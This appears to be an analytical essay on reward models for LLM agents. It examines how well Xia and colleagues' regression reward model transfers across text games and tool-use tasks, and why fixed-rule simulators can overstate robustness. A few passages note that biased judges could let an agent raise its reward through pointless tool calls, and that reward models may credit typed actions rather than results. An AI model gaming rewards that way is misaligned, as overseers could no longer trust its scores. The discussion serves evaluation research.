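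A preliminary experiment motivated the design. Fine-tuning a policy in one environment lowered its scores in the others. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a reward model in one environment and used it to choose among an agent's attempts, the agent's scores mostly rose in other environments too. Their explanation is that policy training fits particular sequences of actions, while a reward model learns how promising a situation is.

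### From tree search to training targets

Xia and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on expert demonstrations for a quarter of the training instructions, to get an agent that succeeds often enough to learn from. The agent then explored the other 12,092 instructions. For each one, a program built a search tree whose nodes are positions in the game and whose branches are actions, repeating four stages 40 times:

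1. Starting from the opening position, move repeatedly to the child with the highest V + 0.5·√(ln N_parent / (1 + N)), until reaching a position with no children. V is the child's estimated value and N is the number of visits so far, so the second term favours neglected positions.
2. Sample five possible next actions from the agent and merge any duplicates.
3. Let the agent play on from each new position to the end, always taking its most likely action, and record the final reward.
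4. Average the new results into the values of all the earlier positions on that branch.

For example, suppose a position has a value of 0.6 after four visits, and the search adds two children, one leading to success and the other to failure. The position's value becomes (4 × 0.6 + 1 + 0) / 6, or about 0.57.

The researchers discarded positions with fewer than three visits, which left about 48,000 with values. They trained a second copy of Llama 3 to predict those values by regression. The results are more interesting because the values depend on one agent and the rules of three games, and so seem an unpromising basis for judging other agents in other games.

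They also built two alternatives. The first was an implicit reward model, trained on 16 finished attempts per instruction and their final rewards. The second was a prompted judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that read all five attempts together and picked one.

### Results by environment

In the main test, an unmodified Llama 3 agent made five attempts at each task, and each reward model picked one of the five. The baseline was a single greedy attempt, in which the agent always chose its most likely output. Most scores measure the percentage of the task completed.

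| Environment | Test tasks | One greedy attempt | Regression model | Implicit model | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webshop (held-in) | 200 | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| Alfworld (held-in) | 134 | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
| Sciworld (held-in) | 90 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| Babyai | 112 | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Jericho | 20 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| Pddl | 60 | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
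| Maze | 25 | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Tool queries | 60 | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Tool operations | 40 | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |
| Overall, weighted by tasks | | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 |

With the regression model, the unweighted mean gain was about 7.6 points in the three held-in environments and 9.7 in the six held-out ones. Taken at face value, these averages mean the reward model was more useful in environments it had not seen.

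Comparing the held-in and held-out gains probably overstates how well the reward model transfers. The largest held-out gain, 28 points in Maze, came from solving seven more mazes out of 25. The next largest was in Babyai, which Xia and colleagues describe as similar to Alfworld and Sciworld. The mean gain in the other four held-out environments was 2.9 points, and the score fell in Pddl. The held-in figure may also be too low, because the Alfworld and Sciworld tests used a different implementation from the training one, with slightly different actions. On the original versions of these games and on Webshop, an agent fine-tuned for all three gained 14.1 points on average.

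Whether held-in or held-out environments gain more also depends on how the agent uses the reward model's scores. Beam search, which kept five positions and tried five next actions from each, raised the overall score to 63.3. Its mean gain was 10.4 points in held-in environments and 8.6 in held-out ones. The Pddl score rose to 41.4, above the greedy baseline, while the Maze score fell back to 72.0.

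Reward models compare more favourably with fine-tuned policies. ATLAS, an agent that other researchers had fine-tuned on seven of the nine environments, scored 15.8 on Pddl, which it had not trained on, while the unmodified model scored 37.7. The regression model lowered the score by only 4.4 points in its worst result. But part of this robustness comes from the selection method. A reward model that chooses among an agent's attempts can't make the agent do anything it would not have done anyway, so even a useless one does limited damage.

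### What random selection would have scored

The gains above mix two effects, because the baseline is a greedy attempt while the five candidates are random samples:

best-of-5 − greedy = (random pick − greedy) + (best-of-5 − random pick)

Only the second bracket measures the reward model. A random pick's expected score is the average of the five attempts. An oracle that always picks the best of the five sets the ceiling, and the reward model's share of the available improvement is

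(best-of-5 − random pick) / (oracle − random pick)

In Maze, for example, the agent's success rate rose from 52% to 80%. If its sampled attempts also succeed 52% of the time and all the mazes are equally hard, an oracle would reach 97.5%, so the reward model captured 62% of the available improvement. But the published numbers would also fit a 70% success rate for the sampled attempts, which could happen if sampling helps the agent avoid going in circles. The reward model's share would then be about a third.

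The gap between greedy and sampled scores can be large. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) reports a gap on mathematics tests of under 2 points for one model and 12 to 18 points for another, which tended to repeat itself endlessly when decoding greedily. *ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a similar study that includes Webshop and Sciworld, lists greedy and sampled baselines separately. Xia and colleagues give no random baseline and plot an oracle only for Pddl.

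The weaker selectors offer a rough substitute for random choice. In Sciworld, the prompted judge's choices scored 19 points below the greedy attempt. Even a poor selector would be very unlikely to do that if the sampled attempts were as good as the greedy one, so they were probably much worse. In Maze, all three selectors beat the greedy attempt by at least 16 points, which suggests that sampling alone helped. If we treat the judge's choices as random, the regression model added about 12.1 points in the held-in environments and 6.9 in the held-out ones. The judge's choices aren't actually random, so these figures are only rough, but they suggest that the reward model lost a substantial part of its benefit in the held-out environments.

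On Pddl, the score with the regression model kept rising as the researchers increased the number of candidates, but with five it was still below the greedy score. A single sampled attempt therefore probably does considerably worse than a greedy one on these puzzles, and the reward model made up only part of the difference.

In an appendix, Xia and colleagues test the reward model directly. They took pairs of positions whose true progress differed by more than 0.3 and checked whether the reward model scored the better position higher, which guessing would get right half the time.

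| Held-out environment | Regression model's accuracy | Prompted judge's accuracy | Regression model's best-of-5 gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94.7% | 65.8% | +28.0 |
| Babyai | 77.0% | 65.7% | +18.5 |
| Tool queries | 72.9% | 81.4% | +6.0 |
| Pddl | 65.4% | 70.7% | −4.4 |
| Jericho | 64.9% | 46.0% | +7.5 |
| Tool operations | 57.9% | 42.1% | +2.3 |

These accuracy figures are better evidence of transfer than the agent scores, since they don't depend on sampling. The regression model beat guessing in every environment, though only narrowly for tool operations, and the two environments with the highest accuracy also had the largest gains. The judge was more accurate than the regression model on Pddl, yet the attempts it picked there scored 10 points lower. It compared two positions in the accuracy test but had to read five long attempts at once in best-of-5. There are no accuracies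 for the three training environments, so the size of the drop in accuracy on unseen environments is unknown.

The researchers also applied the reward model to ordinary reasoning problems. When it chose among five answers, the agent's score rose from 48.4 to 49.2 on one mathematics benchmark and fell from 81.1 to 79.1 on another. They conclude that the reward model acquired reasoning abilities common to such tasks. The results seem to support the opposite conclusion, because a model that could recognise correct solutions should raise the score noticeably when choosing among five.

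### Other agents and more data

All the training positions came from one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter agent. Xia and colleagues then used the reward model, unchanged, to choose among five attempts by other agents. The last two columns are unweighted means.

| Agent | Overall score, greedy | Overall score, best-of-5 | Held-in gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.3 | 19.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
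| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 36.7 | 43.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| AgentGen (a fine-tuned Llama 3, 8 billion) | 38.6 | 44.4 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 52.7 | 61.5 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 52.1 | 59.3 | 10.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 62.4 | 74.9 | 19.1 | 8.0 |

Every agent improved overall, and the strongest improved most. Xia and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalisation, meaning that experience from a cheap agent helps an expensive one. However, a stronger agent can gain more even when the reward model scores both agents equally accurately. For the two largest agents, the gain was much greater in the environments where the reward model had been trained.

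The overall gain of 7.2 points obscures one severe failure. When the reward model guided the Qwen agent on tool queries, the agent's score fell from 80.0 to 48.3. On the same tasks, it had raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama agent's score from 76.1 to 82.1, so the environment alone can't explain the fall. Picking at random among Qwen's sampled attempts would do this badly only if they scored 32 points below its greedy ones, a bigger gap than in the mathematics tests above. More likely, something about Qwen's failed attempts led the reward model to score them highly. Filtering training data with these scores would then have trained the agent on its own mistakes.

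The overall score rose steadily as the reward model was trained on more data, from 57.6 with about 4,000 positions to 61.5 with the full set, or roughly one point for each doubling. The researchers saw no sign of a plateau. They also found that, for equal amounts of data, training the reward model helped more than training the policy.

The extra positions came from the same three games, though, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of adding a fourth. A more relevant experiment compared the general reward model with three others, each trained in a single environment. The general model did better on most of the nine test environments, and the one trained only on Alfworld was relatively weak. Xia and colleagues attribute the general model's advantage to the diversity of its training tasks, and suggest that Alfworld's all-or-nothing reward gave its model less to learn from than the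 partial credit in the other two training environments. Diversity is a plausible explanation, but the general model also had more training data than any of the three.

### Why implicit models depend on wording

The implicit model's overall score of 54.7 was well behind the regression model's 61.5. The sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found in chat models is a likely reason. They explain it by following what happens to the score of some unseen response ȳ after one small training step on a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. For an explicit model, which computes its score from the internal representation h, the change is proportional to

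⟨h(ȳ), h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)⟩

The words themselves don't appear in this expression, so if the language model represents "heat the potato" and "warm up the potato" similarly, raising the score of one also raises the other's.

For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of words, one from each response. Each term is the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient ρ, which depends on the words. ρ is positive when the words are identical but can be negative when they differ, especially if each word would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms. Intuitively, the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so making "heat" more likely leaves less probability for "warm".

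In a simplified case with one-word responses and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model's accuracy on unseen words stays at exactly 50% however long it trains, while an explicit model can rank such words correctly if the representations are well organised. They also trained both kinds of model to score four agreeing responses above four disagreeing ones, on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Both kinds had perfect accuracy on the original responses. On paraphrases, the explicit models' accuracy was still perfect, but the implicit models' fell to about 2%. This is far below chance, which means training had led them to score the disagreeing paraphrases higher.

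A rival explanation is that an implicit model has a harder task, because it must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. A model evidently doesn't need to be able to produce correct responses to recognise them, since the implicit model recognised valid routes on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model, but couldn't produce any.

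The table gives the average ranking accuracy in their larger experiments, which trained the models on chat or on mathematics.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New problems from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
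| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

So implicit models do not transfer worse in general. They did 10 points better than explicit models when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, though the study does not establish why. When it changed from mathematics to chat and code, both kinds scored close to chance. Explicit models are less sensitive to wording, but they still lost almost 9 points on reworded chat.

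The agent results fit this account fairly well. The regression model led the implicit one by an average of 3.4 points on the original versions of the three training environments, with the fine-tuned agent. The lead was 7.5 points on the main test's versions of the same environments, with an unmodified agent that words its commands and reasoning differently. It was 7.4 points in the six held-out environments, so completely new games widened the gap no more than new wording in familiar ones. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the regression model also learned from a value for each step, while the implicit model had only the final reward.

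### Accuracy measured directly on tool use

Studies of tool-using agents, which call software functions instead of typing game commands, come closer to measuring reward accuracy when the environment changes. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) contains 984 decision points from four existing benchmarks. Each has a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, and the reward model must choose between them. Li, Yao and colleagues trained versions of one 4-billion-parameter model on two of the benchmarks and kept the other two for testing. The averages below are calculated from their per-benchmark results.

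| Training method | Accuracy, two held-in benchmarks | Accuracy, two held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 34.0% | 64.9% |
| Imitating the correct choices | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| Imitating a larger model's reasoning and the correct choices | 70.4% | 56.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding correct choices | 78.2% | 79.0% |

Imitation training made the model much better on familiar benchmarks but worse on unfamiliar ones than it was before training. Reinforcement learning improved its performance on both. This is only one small model, but the result is a reason not to judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out tasks from the environments it was trained in. Existing step-scoring models for mathematics or web browsing scored between 49% and 53% overall, which is hardly better than guessing.

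More accurate models also produced larger gains when used to choose among eight attempts, and those below 50% accuracy often made the agent perform worse.

*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) also used reinforcement learning and tested on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers built 30,000 pairs of responses from seven tool-use datasets and labelled each pair with a program that compares function names and arguments against a reference answer. Their ToolRM models read both responses, write an evaluation and choose one. The test set has 2,983 pairs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which was not one of the seven training datasets. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 57.6% to 71.9%, while Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the prompted general models, reached 64.2%.

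When a model compares two responses, the test counts its answer only if it picks the right response in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Models that score each response separately don't have to meet this requirement, and guessing would give them 50%. One of them, InternLM2-7B-Reward, reached 71.2% after training on preferences about dialogue, code and mathematics. That is impressive transfer, but its near-tie with ToolRM is hard to interpret because the two faced different requirements. On the multi-turn tasks, the most agent-like part of the test, InternLM2 scored 61.2% and the best ToolRM model 52.1%.

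Li, Tu and colleagues first trained the model to score one response at a time. It learned to reproduce the spread of scores in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks, so they switched to comparing responses. Xia and colleagues' regression model also scores one attempt at a time, yet it transferred reasonably well. This may be because its targets came from simulated play rather than from matching a reference answer, but neither group tested this.

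The gain in accuracy improved agents' results only slightly. On 823 tasks from another benchmark, with 16 attempts at each, the trained model's choices scored 1.3 points higher than the same model's choices before training.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, which compares entire trajectories, whereas the previous two benchmarks cover only the next action. In each of its 1,171 pairs, two agents attempt the same task with the same tools. Most of the attempts are natural, and the rest contain deliberate faults, such as a forgotten constraint or an invented tool result. Panels of three language models scored the attempts, with extra checks when they disagreed. Two people then judged 291 of the pairs and agreed with each other well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't show how often they agreed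 with the panels.

None of the 21 models tested averaged 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen-Plus, a prompted general model, scored highest at 69.96%, just ahead of a 70-billion-parameter scoring model at 69.21%. Rankings changed with the kind of task. GPT-5 was best at judging whether an agent had properly refused a harmful request, at 84.8%, but scored 45.8% on the hardest multi-turn plans. Most of the dedicated scoring models scored about 50% to 57% on refusals, but one of them was the best of all the models at judging recovery from errors, where the record contains explicit error messages.

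Accuracy was fairly stable on inputs of up to about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several models did worse than guessing. Models that read both trajectories together lost accuracy fastest, probably because their input is twice as long.

When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often preferred the agent that completed the original plan. They also gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged, and preferred unnecessary tool calls to direct answers. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), in which people labelled the individual steps of tool-using agents, similarly finds that language models are biased towards positive labels and struggle to tell harmless exploration from mistakes. A judge with these biases would tend to accept false successes, and an agent trained on its scores could increase its reward by making pointless calls.

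## Why fixed-rule simulators can overstate robustness

A fixed-rule simulator keeps the same dynamics and success checks in training and testing. In ALFWorld, for example, the heat command works in every kitchen. This makes experiments easy to run and repeat, but a reward model can do well in tests by relying on patterns that would fail as soon as a rule changed. The action alone is enough to predict its result, and "unseen" tasks run on the same engine that produced the training data. Robustness tests often change names but not rules, and the simulator supplies clean labels that are missing in deployment.

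### Scoring the action or the result

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two exits. The left exit leads to the wrong room and the right exit to the correct one, and the game prints the name of the room the agent enters. One reward model gives 1 for going right and 0 for going left. Another ignores the exit and gives 1 if the agent ends up in the correct room. As long as each exit keeps leading to the same room, both models are always correct, so no test in this world can distinguish them.

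Someone then swaps the exits. The table assumes an agent that picks an exit at random.

| | Model that rewards "right" | Model that reads the room |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original exits | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, swapped exits | 0% | 100% |
| Best-of-5 success, original exits | 97% | 97% |
| Best-of-5 success, swapped exits | 3% | 97% |

After the swap, a random choice among the five attempts would succeed half the time. The model that rewards "right" picks a failed attempt unless all five went left, so using it is far worse than having no reward model. Reinforcement learning on its scores would train the policy to enter the wrong room every time.

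More training data from the original world would not help. Suppose the simulator swaps the exits in a share q of the training attempts. A model that sees only the action can do no better than predict 1 − q for "right" and q for "left", which leaves an average squared error of

q(1 − q)

A model that uses information about the room has an error of zero. Training favours it over a model that ignores the room only because of the difference in their errors. That difference is 0.25 if the simulator swaps the exits half the time and about 0.01 if it swaps them once in a hundred attempts. In a fixed-rule simulator, the difference is exactly zero, however many attempts the developer collects.

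Real reward models start from language models, which may use the room's name anyway because of what they learned from ordinary text. Xia and colleagues ran a relevant experiment with a regression model that normally receives the agent's actions, written thoughts and observations, except the observation after the last action. In the two-exit world, that missing observation is the room's name, so a model with this input would have to base its score on the exit. The omission matters less in longer tasks, where the input includes the results of all earlier actions.

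They then varied the input and used each version to choose among five attempts. The last two columns are unweighted means of the per-environment results.

| What the reward model reads | Overall score | Three held-in environments | Six held-out environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard input | 61.5 | 60.1 | 56.7 |
| Standard input plus the last result | 62.0 | 60.4 | 57.0 |
| No observations | 61.2 | 58.4 | 56.8 |
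| No thoughts | 61.1 | 59.1 | 57.5 |
| Actions alone | 58.3 | 58.0 | 47.2 |
| No reward model (one greedy attempt) | 52.7 | 52.5 | 47.0 |

Adding the last result gained only half a point. Xia and colleagues suggest the model may be able to infer the result by itself. In a fixed-rule simulator that inference is nearly always right, so the experiment can't show what happens when the inference is wrong.

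They also conclude that the model relies mainly on actions, and that developers could drop everything else to save computing time without much loss. The overall score supports this, but more than half its weight comes from the three training environments. There, the actions-only model kept 5.6 of the 7.6 points that the standard model gained over a greedy attempt. In the held-out environments it kept almost none of the gain. Much of that loss came from Maze, where the score fell from 80 to 44. The value of a move in Maze depends on the agent's position. Even without Maze, the held-out gain shrinks from 6.0 points to 1.8. One would expect this if the actions-only model had learned which commands tend to work in the training games.

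The small effect of removing only the observations is harder to interpret, because a reward model can infer some of them from the agent's thoughts and actions. The thoughts often restate what the agent has just seen, and the actions respond to it. For example, an agent that finds the fridge empty looks elsewhere. The experiment also measured the agent's scores, not the reward model's accuracy.

### New tasks on the same engine

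Testing on held-out tasks doesn't expose this shortcut if the tasks run on the engine that produced the training data. With an agent fine-tuned for the three training games, Xia and colleagues' regression and implicit reward models both raised the success rate in the original ALFWorld from 71.6% to 94.8%. The reward models had not seen the test tasks, but the heat command worked as it had in training. A model would do well on such a test whether it checked that the potato was hot or only that the agent had typed "heat".

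Research on policies shows that training can improve an agent much more on harder tasks in the same environment than in new environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning in one of five text environments, using rewards from the environments' own programs. Training a 7-billion-parameter agent on only the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones by 60 points. On average, agents of this size gained 41 points in the environment where they trained and 3.4 points in the other four. One trained in ALFWorld gained 65.4 points there and 3.1 elsewhere. Across both agent sizes in the study, scores fell in 12 of the 40 cases where an agent was tested outside its training environment. A later abstract of the study, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls the transfer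 "unstable".

The worst case involved BabyAI, which prints a list of valid actions at every step. After training there, the larger agent's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, which Xi and colleagues attribute to the agent depending on the list. A reward model could come to depend on similar features. For instance, ALFWorld answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens." A reward model trained there might treat that reply as the sign of a mistake and miss mistakes in a game that words its replies differently. This is a guess, because the experiments tested only policies.

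A simulator can be difficult and unpredictable and still have fixed rules. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company that an agent must keep solvent for 132 months. Random shocks disturb its revenue and spending every month, requests for funding succeed or fail by chance, and the money arrives after a random delay of one to six months. The company stayed solvent to the end in only 16% of runs. But the equations that calculate its cash are the same in every run, and the wider economy follows a fixed path taken from historical data. The researchers disguised the dates so that agents couldn't use their knowledge of history. They didn't test reward models, but a reward model trained on many runs could still learn in which months raising money tends to work, and would be wrong in any other economy.

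Completely new environments are a better test, and the six that Xia and colleagues held out did have new dynamics. But a new game usually also has new commands and descriptions, so it seldom tests whether a reward model keeps applying an old rule after that rule has changed. Swapping the exits does test this, because the same action now deserves the opposite score.

### Perturbations that change only the names

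Xia and colleagues also tested robustness by rewording ALFWorld's commands. The test comes from Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, who designed it to find out whether fine-tuned agents had memorised particular commands. It has five rules:

| Rule | Original | Changed to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heat, cool or clean an object "with" an appliance | heat, cool or clean it "using" the appliance |
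| 2 | "go to" a place | "move to" the place |
| 3 | "take" an object "from" a place | "from" the place "take" the object |
| 4 | a space between an item's name and number ("potato 1") | no space ("potato1") |
| 5 | ALFWorld data in the training set | no ALFWorld data, and a retrained model |

Under rules 1 to 4, the researchers changed the game and the examples in the agent's prompt to match, so the new commands did exactly what the old ones had done. Rule 5 doesn't change the game.

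The comparison includes AgentGym and Agent-FLAN, which other researchers fine-tuned on data that included ALFWorld, and AgentRefine, which Fu, He and colleagues trained without ALFWorld data. These three agents and the plain Llama 3 model work without a reward model. The figures are success rates in percent, and the column for rules 1 to 4 is calculated from the separate results.

| Agent | Original wording | Mean of rules 1–4 | Rule 5 | Published average |
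|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGym | 61.9 | 37.5 | 5.9 | 36.3 |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2 | 38.2 | 1.5 | 36.9 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 50.4 | 44.8 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3 | 22.4 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 with the regression reward model | 54.5 | 51.3 | 54.5 | 52.4 |

Xia and colleagues emphasise the published average, where their system leads AgentGym by 52.4 to 36.3. That average covers the original wording and all five rules. AgentGym leads on the original wording, and rule 5 lowers its average for a reason unrelated to rewording. On rules 1 to 4 alone, AgentGym still loses 24 points, while the system with the reward model loses only 3.

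Much of this steadiness may come from the agent. Xia and colleagues' system uses Llama 3 as its agent, and plain Llama 3 lost only 1.5 points in the tests by Fu, He and colleagues. If the two set-ups are comparable, the reward model and the extra attempts together added 32 points with the original wording and 30 with the new wording, so the reward model probably kept most of its value when the commands changed. With 134 tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which makes the smaller differences in the table unreliable.

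Rule 5 apparently didn't test the reward model. The reward model had learned from ALFWorld, so retraining it without that data should have changed the results at least slightly. But the system's success rate and partial-credit score are identical to those for the original wording. This suggests that Xia and colleagues applied the rule only to the agent, which had no ALFWorld training to remove.

None of the rules changes what any command does. Heating commands still heat, every appliance works, and the same final states count as successes. A reward model that gives credit for typing a heating command would pass as long as it recognised "using" as well as "with". The equivalent test in the two-exit world would be to rename "right" as "go right". The rules also never swap two existing names, such as "heat" and "cool". To pass after such a swap, the reward model would have had to check what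 happened to the potato.

### Labels that deployment lacks

A simulator also provides an exact record of whether each attempt succeeded, and Xia and colleagues calculated their step values from these records. On a live website, even the correct answer to a task may change.

*WebFovea* (2026) found that in a set of 100 public tasks on live websites, 13 reference answers no longer matched the site, either because the data had changed or because the site defined the quantity differently. One answer depended on whether global warming potential covers 20 years or 100. The researchers could not reach another 16 sites from their network. According to *WebForge* (2026), earlier work found that 12% of the tasks sampled from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, expired within a year.

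Bad labels distort measurements of a reward model's accuracy. If 13% of the labels are wrong, and the reward model's own errors are unrelated to the labels' errors, a model that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right about 80% of the time. Outdated answers do more harm in training than random mistakes, because correct attempts at the same tasks are consistently labelled as failures and the reward model learns to prefer the old answer.

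Using another model as the judge doesn't fully solve this. *WebForge* also cites a study in which GPT-4o's judgements of agents' web attempts matched people's only 68% of the time. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that tests web agents on past versions of websites, says it avoids the live web partly because the accuracy of such judges hasn't been broadly checked, and partly because a study would have to run for years to capture important changes to a site.

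A few studies have compared frozen and live systems directly. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks on simulated sites, also tests three agents on 70 additional tasks on real sites.

| Agent's model | Simulated sites | Real sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 5.7 |

The two stronger agents scored about a third lower on the real sites. But the tasks were different, and many real sites block automated visitors, so changed rules are only one possible cause. The three agents ranked in the same order in both settings, which suggests that a simulator can identify the better agent even if it doesn't accurately predict how often that agent will succeed.

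In *LiveWeb-IE*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by testing programs on saved copies and current versions of the same websites. In these programs, a language model writes reusable rules for extracting facts from a page. Their F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that are extracted, was on average more than 15% lower on the current versions. The likely cause is changes in layout, because the rules depend on how the page's code is arranged.

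Neither comparison involved a reward model. To test one this way, researchers would use it to score the same agent on a frozen site and on the live version, and have people label the attempts on both.

### A frozen reward model under new physics

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, did change the rules after training a reward model. Their agent can pick up and put down coloured blocks on a grid of 25 squares. The 990 instructions describe arrangements, such as a red circle directly north of a blue square.

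The method, called AGILE, trains the reward model and the policy together. The reward model D receives an instruction c and a picture of the grid s, and estimates the probability that the picture satisfies the instruction. It never sees the agent's actions. Training minimises

−log D(c, g) for each example g of a completed instruction

−log(1 − D(c, s)) for each state s that the policy reached

and the policy receives a reward of 1 whenever D(c, s) is above 0.5. This creates a problem as the policy improves, because more and more of the states it reaches are successes that the training treats as failures. The researchers' remedy was to discard the 75% of those states that the reward model scored highest and to learn only from the rest. The reward model's accuracy then peaked at 99.5%. In a separate test with a tenth of the instructions held out of training, the agent did as well on those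 as on the others.

The researchers then made all red squares immovable. An agent told to put a circle north of a red square could no longer move the square, but it could usually still carry the circle to it. On instructions that mention a red square, the policy's success rate fell from 98% to 52%. They froze the reward model and used its scores to train the policy further in the new world, which raised the success rate to 69.3%.

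The frozen reward model was therefore still useful after the rules changed. The theory of state-only rewards predicts this, and one would expect it of a model that scores the result and ignores the action. A model that rewarded picking up the red square would have kept directing the agent to an object it couldn't move.

The policy regained only 17 of the 46 points it had lost, and the experiment doesn't show why. Some instructions had become impossible, though Bahdanau and colleagues say these were few. The reward model may have made more mistakes in the new world, or the policy may have needed more training. The researchers could have helped separate these explanations by training another policy on the true reward under the new physics, or by measuring the reward model's accuracy after the change, but they describe doing neither. They also retrained the policy on the test episodes themselves,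 so 69.3% measures how well it adapted to those episodes, not how well it would do on new ones.

The change was also easy for the reward model to handle. Fixing some blocks in place reduced the number of pictures the agent could produce but added no new ones. Each picture showed the whole grid, so the reward model never had to infer a hidden fact from an action. An unplugged microwave is harder in both respects, because the record may contain an unfamiliar message or no sign of the failure.

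The reward model also needed a lot of clean data. The agent reached a 60% success rate with 8,000 examples of completed instructions, but needed about 130,000 to perform its best. A program generated those examples, and it would be difficult to write one that does the same for most office or web tasks.

### Simulators that vary

Developers can vary a simulator's rules. For example, they could edit a few lines of ALFWorld's rules to create kitchens where the microwave heats only when plugged in. The calculation for the two exits implies that a reward model that ignored results would make serious errors if such kitchens were common in the training data. The simulator would still supply exact labels, so it is better than the live web for teaching a reward model to take results into account.

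For this to work, the record has to show the result, and no separate cue must reliably reveal the variation. If a sign in the hall always said when the exits had been swapped, a reward model could infer the result from the sign and the action without using any information about the room itself, and it would fail when the sign was wrong.

Recent work has made training environments much more varied, but the evidence so far concerns policies rather than reward models. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used language models to build simulated personal computers. Each belongs to an invented person and accumulates files, messages and records over several simulated days. They trained two agents on 308 tasks on these computers and tested them on eight outside benchmarks of web and computer use. The larger agent's average score rose from 42.8 to 53.4 and the smaller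 one's from 21.8 to 30.0, with improvements on all eight benchmarks.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn useful skills in synthetic worlds, but part of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Both agents first copied 100 of that model's attempts, and without that step the larger agent's score rose by 5.3 points instead of 10.6. The worlds also share 15 copied websites and 8 software services, so their contents vary much more than their rules do. For example, a shopping cart presumably works the same way for every invented person.

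The rewards came from generated checking programs, which also had to be checked. Wang, Wu and colleagues accepted a task only if its program agreed with two model-based judges on all six trial attempts, and only if the task didn't count as complete before the agent had done anything. They also required at least one successful attempt, rejected tasks that were too easy, and tested whether a judge would keep to its verdict when told the opposite. To see how much each check mattered, they trained the smaller agent by imitation on tasks built without that check. With all the checks, its average on three outside benchmarks rose from 29.5 to 35.3. Without the requirement that the judges agree, it ended at 28.8, slightly lower than before training. A synthetic environment therefore doesn't guarantee correct labels. On 100 sampled attempts, the finished programs agreed with the majority of three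 judge models 95% of the time, but the judges were language models too and could make the same mistakes.

Fu, He and colleagues had earlier used a language model as the simulator. GPT-4o generated a place, its objects and its valid commands, then played both the game master and a player who makes mistakes and corrects them. AgentRefine, trained on these games, was the agent whose performance stayed steady when ALFWorld's commands changed. In four unseen environments, its success rate averaged about 24%, weighted by the number of tasks, barely above the 23% of the ordinary Llama 3 chat model. Labels were also a weak point here, as GPT-4's judgement of whether a step was a mistake differed from a human annotator's in 12 of 100 cases.

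Variety and realism may matter less than what an environment requires of the agent. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an agent in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The agent's success rate on science experiments was 18% before this training. It fell to 13% after training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, and to 10% after training in ALFWorld, whose household tasks are much more similar to the experiments. The researchers argue that environments preserve other skills better when they show the agent more text at each step and require longer plans. Sokoban does show much more text than ALFWorld, about 3,100 characters against 1,600, but its attempts are barely longer on average, at 44 steps against 42. With only four environments, other explanations could also fit the results.

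They tested the part about text by adding irrelevant details to half of the training attempts, such as a monitor in the kitchen showing a shopping page. This raised the agents' raw success rates in unseen environments by 6% to 33% in relative terms. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, though, the agent still did worse than before its reinforcement learning, so the extra text mostly reduced the damage from training in a single environment.

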